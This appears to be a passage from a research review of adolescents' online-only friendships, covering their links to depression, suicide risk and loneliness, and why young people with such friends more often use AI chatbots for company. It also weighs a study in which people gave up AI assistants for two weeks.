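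This is what social compensation predicts, and it comes from a study of online-only friendships that measured thoughts of suicide twice. A girl who has fallen out with her two best friends may badly need somebody who isn't part of the argument. But she does have in-person friends, so the study doesn't show what happens to young people who have none. It also has few people to compare. If a tenth of the adolescents had thoughts of suicide, that would be 63 people. Splitting them evenly by friendship stress and by whether they had an online-only friend would give four groups of about 16.

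*Social media use and prospective suicidal thoughts and behaviors among adolescents* reports on 100 adolescents in intensive outpatient treatment for depression and suicidality. Those who used social media and messaging less were more likely to have thoughts of suicide with a plan over the next 30 days, though not more likely to act on them. Contact with friends may be protective, or adolescents who were getting worse may have withdrawn from their friends. The messages may also have gone mostly to classmates rather than online-only friends.

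A larger study had less encouraging results for depression. Kilic, Maheux and colleagues (2026), in *Intimate disclosure in online‐only friendships predicts adolescents' depressive symptoms*, surveyed 1,089 Florida pupils aged 13 to 19 in October 2019 and again four months later. They expected pupils with online-only friends to become less depressed. At the start, these pupils had slightly more depressive symptoms than the others (a correlation of 0.13). After accounting for those initial symptoms, the researchers found that having an online-only friend barely predicted later symptoms.

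The difference in symptoms at the start is probably a little larger than it looks. Boys were more likely than girls to have an online-only friend (63% versus 49%) and had fewer symptoms, so pupils with online-only friends look better off than they would if boys and girls were compared separately.

The flat result over time doesn't contradict Massing-Schaffer and colleagues, because Kilic and colleagues averaged over all pupils and did not look separately at those with stressful friendships. Their question also covered any online friend, not just close ones, and the correlation between pupils' two answers implies that about one in four changed their answer on whether they had an online-only friend. Many of these friendships evidently begin or end within months, and one that ended in November was unlikely to do much for a pupil's mood in February.

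Pupils who confided more in their online-only friends had, on average, more symptoms four months later than pupils who had started out equally depressed but confided less, again contrary to what the researchers expected. Each extra point on a five-point confiding scale went with about 9% more symptoms. For a pupil who would otherwise score 10 on the 26-point symptom scale, that is a rise of just under one point. The effect is small, and only this one of the four predictions tested gave a significant result, so the finding needs to be replicated.

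Confiding may do harm if two friends go over the same troubles every night and neither feels any better. But his parents' separation could lead a boy to confide more in October and also make him more depressed by February. One question on the confiding scale asked how much pupils talked with online friends about mental health, and pupils whose mental health is getting worse have more to talk about. Another asked whether they were closer to their online friends than to their in-person ones, so a high score can partly mean that a pupil relies on online friends in place of others. According to social compensation, these are the pupils who should benefit.

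Advice for families is more positive. UF/IFAS, a University of Florida institute that publishes public guidance, says that sharing difficult feelings with close, dependable online friends can relieve loneliness and signs of depression. On average, the results for the Florida pupils don't support this, though the pupils weren't asked how dependable their friends were.

A friend's own mental health matters too. Long, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Socialization of Suicide Risk in Adolescent Friendships*, followed 93 pairs of friends for six months. Suicide risk did not generally spread from one friend to the other, but it did spread to the friends of adolescents who had injured themselves in the past year. The study looked at friendships in general, not online-only ones. If the same happens online, a teenager who makes friends in a group for people who self-harm could find both understanding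 and more exposure to risk.

### LGBTQ young people and gamers

LGBTQ young people seem likely to benefit, but the recent American figures are for adults. Sidoti (2026), in *LGBTQ Americans Stand Out for Being Part of Online Communities*, reports that LGBTQ adults are more likely than others to join online communities, though some leave because people are harassed there. This and McClain's finding that LGBTQ adults more often meet friends online show where they look for company, but not whether a gay 16-year-old with an online-only friend is less lonely than one without.

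Counting in-person friends could also miss the people who benefit. A lesbian teenager in a small town may have four good friends at school and still know nobody else who is gay. She is one of the "rich" by number of friends, so if an online-only friend helped her a lot, a researcher might count it as evidence against social compensation. It would be better to measure whether she has anyone nearby to talk to about being gay.

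Collecting such evidence in 16 countries would be difficult. Kenya, for example, was one of the two countries with face-to-face interviews. Same-sex relations are illegal there, and few young people would tell an interviewer that they were gay.

Evidence on gaming friendships is just as indirect. In the Digital Wellness Lab's 2025 survey, boys felt more belonging in gaming spaces than girls did, but people can feel they belong in a space without having a close friend there. Games may plausibly help shy people in particular, since a team always has something to do and to talk about. To test this, researchers would need to compare online-only friends who play together with those who met in other ways, among people who play for the same number of hours.

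### Risks of online-only friends

*What friendships really look like these days* (Van Zalk and Monks, 2020) lists cyberbullying, compulsive internet use and sexual images being shared beyond their intended recipient among the risks of talking with peers online. It also lists benefits, such as new relationships and feeling closer to existing friends. Most of the risks also apply to friends known in person. A classmate can bully by phone, and an intimate photo may do more damage if the person who has it knows everyone at school.

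Deception is much easier when two people have never met. A pupil who lies about his age at school will soon be found out, but an adult can pose as a 16-year-old online for months because nobody the young person knows can confirm who he is. He can offer sympathy, ask for secrets or pictures, and later use them to threaten the young person.

Questions about friendship quality would not reveal exploitation while it was happening, because a teenager being deceived by an adult may sincerely describe the friendship as close and supportive. Averages also hide rare harm, just as they hide benefits to a few people. If one in every 100 young people with an online-only friend fell three steps on the ladder because of exploitation, the group's average would fall by 0.03 steps, too little for a survey of this size to detect.

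The young people who could gain most from online-only friendships may also face the greatest risk. Scott and colleagues cite research by Schouten and colleagues in which socially anxious teenagers valued the control and lack of visible cues online, and valuing these features was associated with feeling less inhibited and sharing more about themselves. Sharing more can help them make friends with strangers, but it also gives dishonest people personal information to exploit.

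Honest online-only friends are also limited in the help they can give. UF/IFAS notes that teenagers with thoughts of suicide are more likely to turn to other young people than to adults, and some of them will turn to online friends. A friend from school could go to the teenager's home or phone a parent, but an online-only friend may not know the teenager's surname or which town to give the emergency services.

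## Why are young people with online-only friends more likely to use AI for company?

The survey found this link but can't show what causes it. These young people may use chatbots in addition to their human friends or in place of some of them. Something else, such as being at ease with typed conversation, may also lead them both to make online-only friends and to use AI for company. Chatbots are probably not replacing online-only friends on a large scale, because young people who have such friends use AI for company more than others do. Chatbots may take some time away from friends nearby, as a recent experiment suggests AI use in general does.

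### How many young people use AI for company

AI companionship means using a chatbot for company or as a friend. It was the least common of the three uses that Gault reports: 82% of respondents had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. (The 68% is a different figure from the 68% of young people with close online friends who want more time in person.)

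Gault also writes that 33% "had an AI companion", which suggests something more lasting than using AI for company. A student who once chatted with ChatGPT on a dull train journey has used AI for company but might not consider it a friend.

About 7% of young people have no close in-person friend, and 33% use AI for company. Even if everyone in the first group uses AI this way, nearly four in five of the young people who do so have a close in-person friend. They may still see that friend less often than they would without the chatbot.

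Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI of any kind. About 20% of them use it daily, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil.

In late 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed a younger group, about 3,000 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France, for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026). Around a third of those in the United States and Brazil, and fewer than a quarter in France, frequently used chatbots to socialise. These results aren't comparable with Gallup's figure, which is also a third, because the Lab counted only frequent use and left out teenagers who had never tried a chatbot.

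Most of these teenagers did not think a chatbot can serve as a friend. Even in Brazil, where they were keenest on AI, only 48% thought it could.

### Why ratings of AI and human friends don't compare

Almost half of the Australians who used AI for company rated the relationship high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was more common than a high or low one.

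The researchers warn against comparing these figures with the shares who rate their human friendships highly (41% for in-person friends and 26% for online-only ones), because young people may expect different things of an AI companion and a human friend. On that comparison, Australians would seem to get more from chatbots than most young people get from their friends.

Young people may rate chatbots highly partly because they expect less of them than of friends. A girl may give her best friend a lower rating for forgetting her birthday but not do the same to a chatbot, because she probably never expected it to remember. A 17-year-old French boy told Bickham and colleagues that AI rarely disappoints him because "from the start, I expect nothing from AI". He could rate a chatbot highly and still miss his friends far more than he would miss the chatbot.

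The group rating in-person friends also differs from the group rating AI. Nearly everyone has an in-person friend to rate, including people who get on badly with theirs. Only a third have used AI for company, and those who found it hollow may have stopped using it after a day or two and barely remember it.

The gap between Australia and Poland is too large to be due to chance. If a third of the roughly 1,000 respondents in each country rated an AI companion, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points under simple random sampling. But Australians may rate everything higher, or AI companions may attract mostly enthusiasts in Australia but mostly curious people in Poland. Comparing how people in the two countries rate their human friends would help test the first explanation.

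### How large the link could be

Neither Gault nor *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site SecurityLab, says how much more likely young people with online-only friends were to use AI for company. They also don't say whether the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

The other figures set only loose limits. If 37% of young people have an online-only friend and 33% use AI for company, any of these invented results would fit:

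| Use AI for company, with an online-only friend | Use AI for company, without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 31% | 1.3 |
| 45% | 26% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 17% | 7.3 |

The size of the gap matters because ordinary differences between the groups, such as gender, could easily explain a small one. In the Lab's 2025 survey, 57% of American boys and 43% of girls had a close online-only friend. Bickham and colleagues found that 39% of American boys and 24% of girls frequently used chatbots to socialise. If gender were the only link between having such a friend and socialising with chatbots, about 33% of teenagers with an online-only friend would frequently socialise with chatbots, compared with about 30% of the rest. Gender would probably matter less in other countries, since nearly all the significant differences between boys and girls in the chatbot survey were in the United States.

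Loneliness could contribute about as much. People who used AI as a friend and people who often talk with strangers or online-only friends both reported more loneliness. Suppose 33% of young people with an online-only friend are very lonely, compared with 23% of the others, and that half of very lonely people use AI for company, compared with 27% of everyone else. Then 34.6% of those with an online-only friend would use AI for company, compared with 32.3% of the others. The difference is small because most people in both groups are not very lonely.

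Gender and loneliness together might produce a gap of about four points. That would account for nearly all of the difference in the first row of the table, but only a fraction of the differences in the other two. Pooling the 16 countries could widen the gap further if, for example, young people in Brazil both use AI more and have more online-only friends.

### Supplement, substitute or shared cause

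A girl in Leeds whose closest online-only friend lives in Australia might talk to a chatbot in the evening, while her friend is asleep. The chatbot supplements her friendships if she would otherwise have watched television, but substitutes for a classmate if she would otherwise have phoned one. Or she may have both the online friend and the chatbot because she finds typing easier than speaking, in which case neither led to the other.

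In the sentences Gault quotes, the researchers say their results don't establish whether AI companionship "supplements or substitutes for human relationships". They mention "other circumstances" only when discussing loneliness, but it is just as possible that a shared cause leads young people both to have online-only friends and to use AI for company.

Young people who use AI for company are more likely to have online-only friends, which suggests that chatbots don't often replace those friends altogether. A chatbot could still take up some of the time a person used to spend with an online-only friend, or it could replace in-person company. For example, a boy who gets on badly with his classmates might turn to both an online-only friend and a chatbot instead.

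Bickham and colleagues have some evidence that teenagers use AI in addition to other people, at least for advice. At least half of those who had asked a chatbot for advice also asked a parent, carer or someone their own age about the same thing. This doesn't show how often they would have asked those people without the chatbot. A boy who asks both his father and ChatGPT about university may ask his father fewer questions than he otherwise would. The finding is also weak evidence about company, because people often want a second opinion on a decision but don't need to talk about their day twice.

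The same survey gives some support to the idea that ease with typed conversation leads to both.

| Teenagers who agree | United States, daily users | United States, others | Brazil, daily users | Brazil, others | France, daily users | France, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is easier or more comfortable than a real person | 65% | 36% | 66% | 44% | 52% | 36% |
| A chatbot helps me feel less lonely | 57% | 27% | 57% | 32% | 41% | 24% |

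At least two thirds of the teenagers also said a chatbot they often used was "warm", and more than three quarters in the United States and France called it "nonjudgmental". Socially anxious teenagers may like talking to people online for similar reasons.

But online-only friends are people too, so a teenager who finds chatbots easier than people because people judge him may be just as wary of strangers on a gaming server. Being comfortable with text, whether a person or a chatbot is replying, could instead lead to both online-only friendships and using AI for company, but the Lab's question doesn't measure it. Daily use could also come first and make teenagers more comfortable with chatbots. Bickham and colleagues did not compare teenagers with and without online-only friends, so their figures show only that finding chatbots easier than people is a plausible explanation.

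### What happens when people give up AI

An experiment can directly test whether AI use replaces time with other people. If it does, people who stop using AI should spend more time with others.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tried this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to give them up for only one day. Software blocked more than thirty popular assistants, and participants answered surveys before, during and after the two weeks.

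Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. If 30% of people were lonely to begin with and scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would lower the share to about 27%. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true effect could be almost twice as big or close to zero.

The two-week group also met more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. In the daily surveys, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight. Time spent working did not change noticeably. This is what substitution predicts, but participants knew what they had given up, so some may have made an extra effort to see people, or reported feeling less lonely because they thought they should.

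Their own accounts suggest that replacing a chatbot with a person was only part of it. About 8% of the comments from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Another 42% described little or no change in the writer's social life.

The effect of stopping also didn't depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day. If AI simply took up hours that would have gone to friends, the heaviest users should have gained most. Those who had held a ChatGPT account longest did gain more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

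Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If people who were pleased with their break from AI were more likely to reply, the benefit would look larger than it was.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary AI use can displace a little in-person contact, but weaker evidence about AI companionship, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. People who use a chatbot for company might gain more from giving it up, because it fills time they could spend with friends, but they might gain less, or become lonelier, if nobody is free to take its place. Zhao and colleagues did not report separate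 results for people with online-only friends, who might have spent the extra time online with those friends instead of meeting anyone.

Zhao and colleagues report that two earlier studies of explicitly social uses of AI found limited evidence of changes in psychological wellbeing. The studies, by Kirk and colleagues in 2025 and Ibrahim and colleagues in 2026, followed people over similar periods. Their results are evidence against large harms or benefits within weeks, but a small change in loneliness is still possible. Zhao's own participants became less lonely without any clear change in their wider wellbeing.

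SecurityLab describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which students' loneliness fell by about 9% after talking with other students and by 2% after talking with a chatbot. It doesn't give the number of students, so the gap may be imprecise. If the gap is roughly right, a teenager who talks to a chatbot when nobody else is awake loses nothing and may feel slightly better. But a teenager who talks to it instead of a friend gives up most of the relief the friend would have provided, even if she truthfully says the chatbot makes her feel less lonely.
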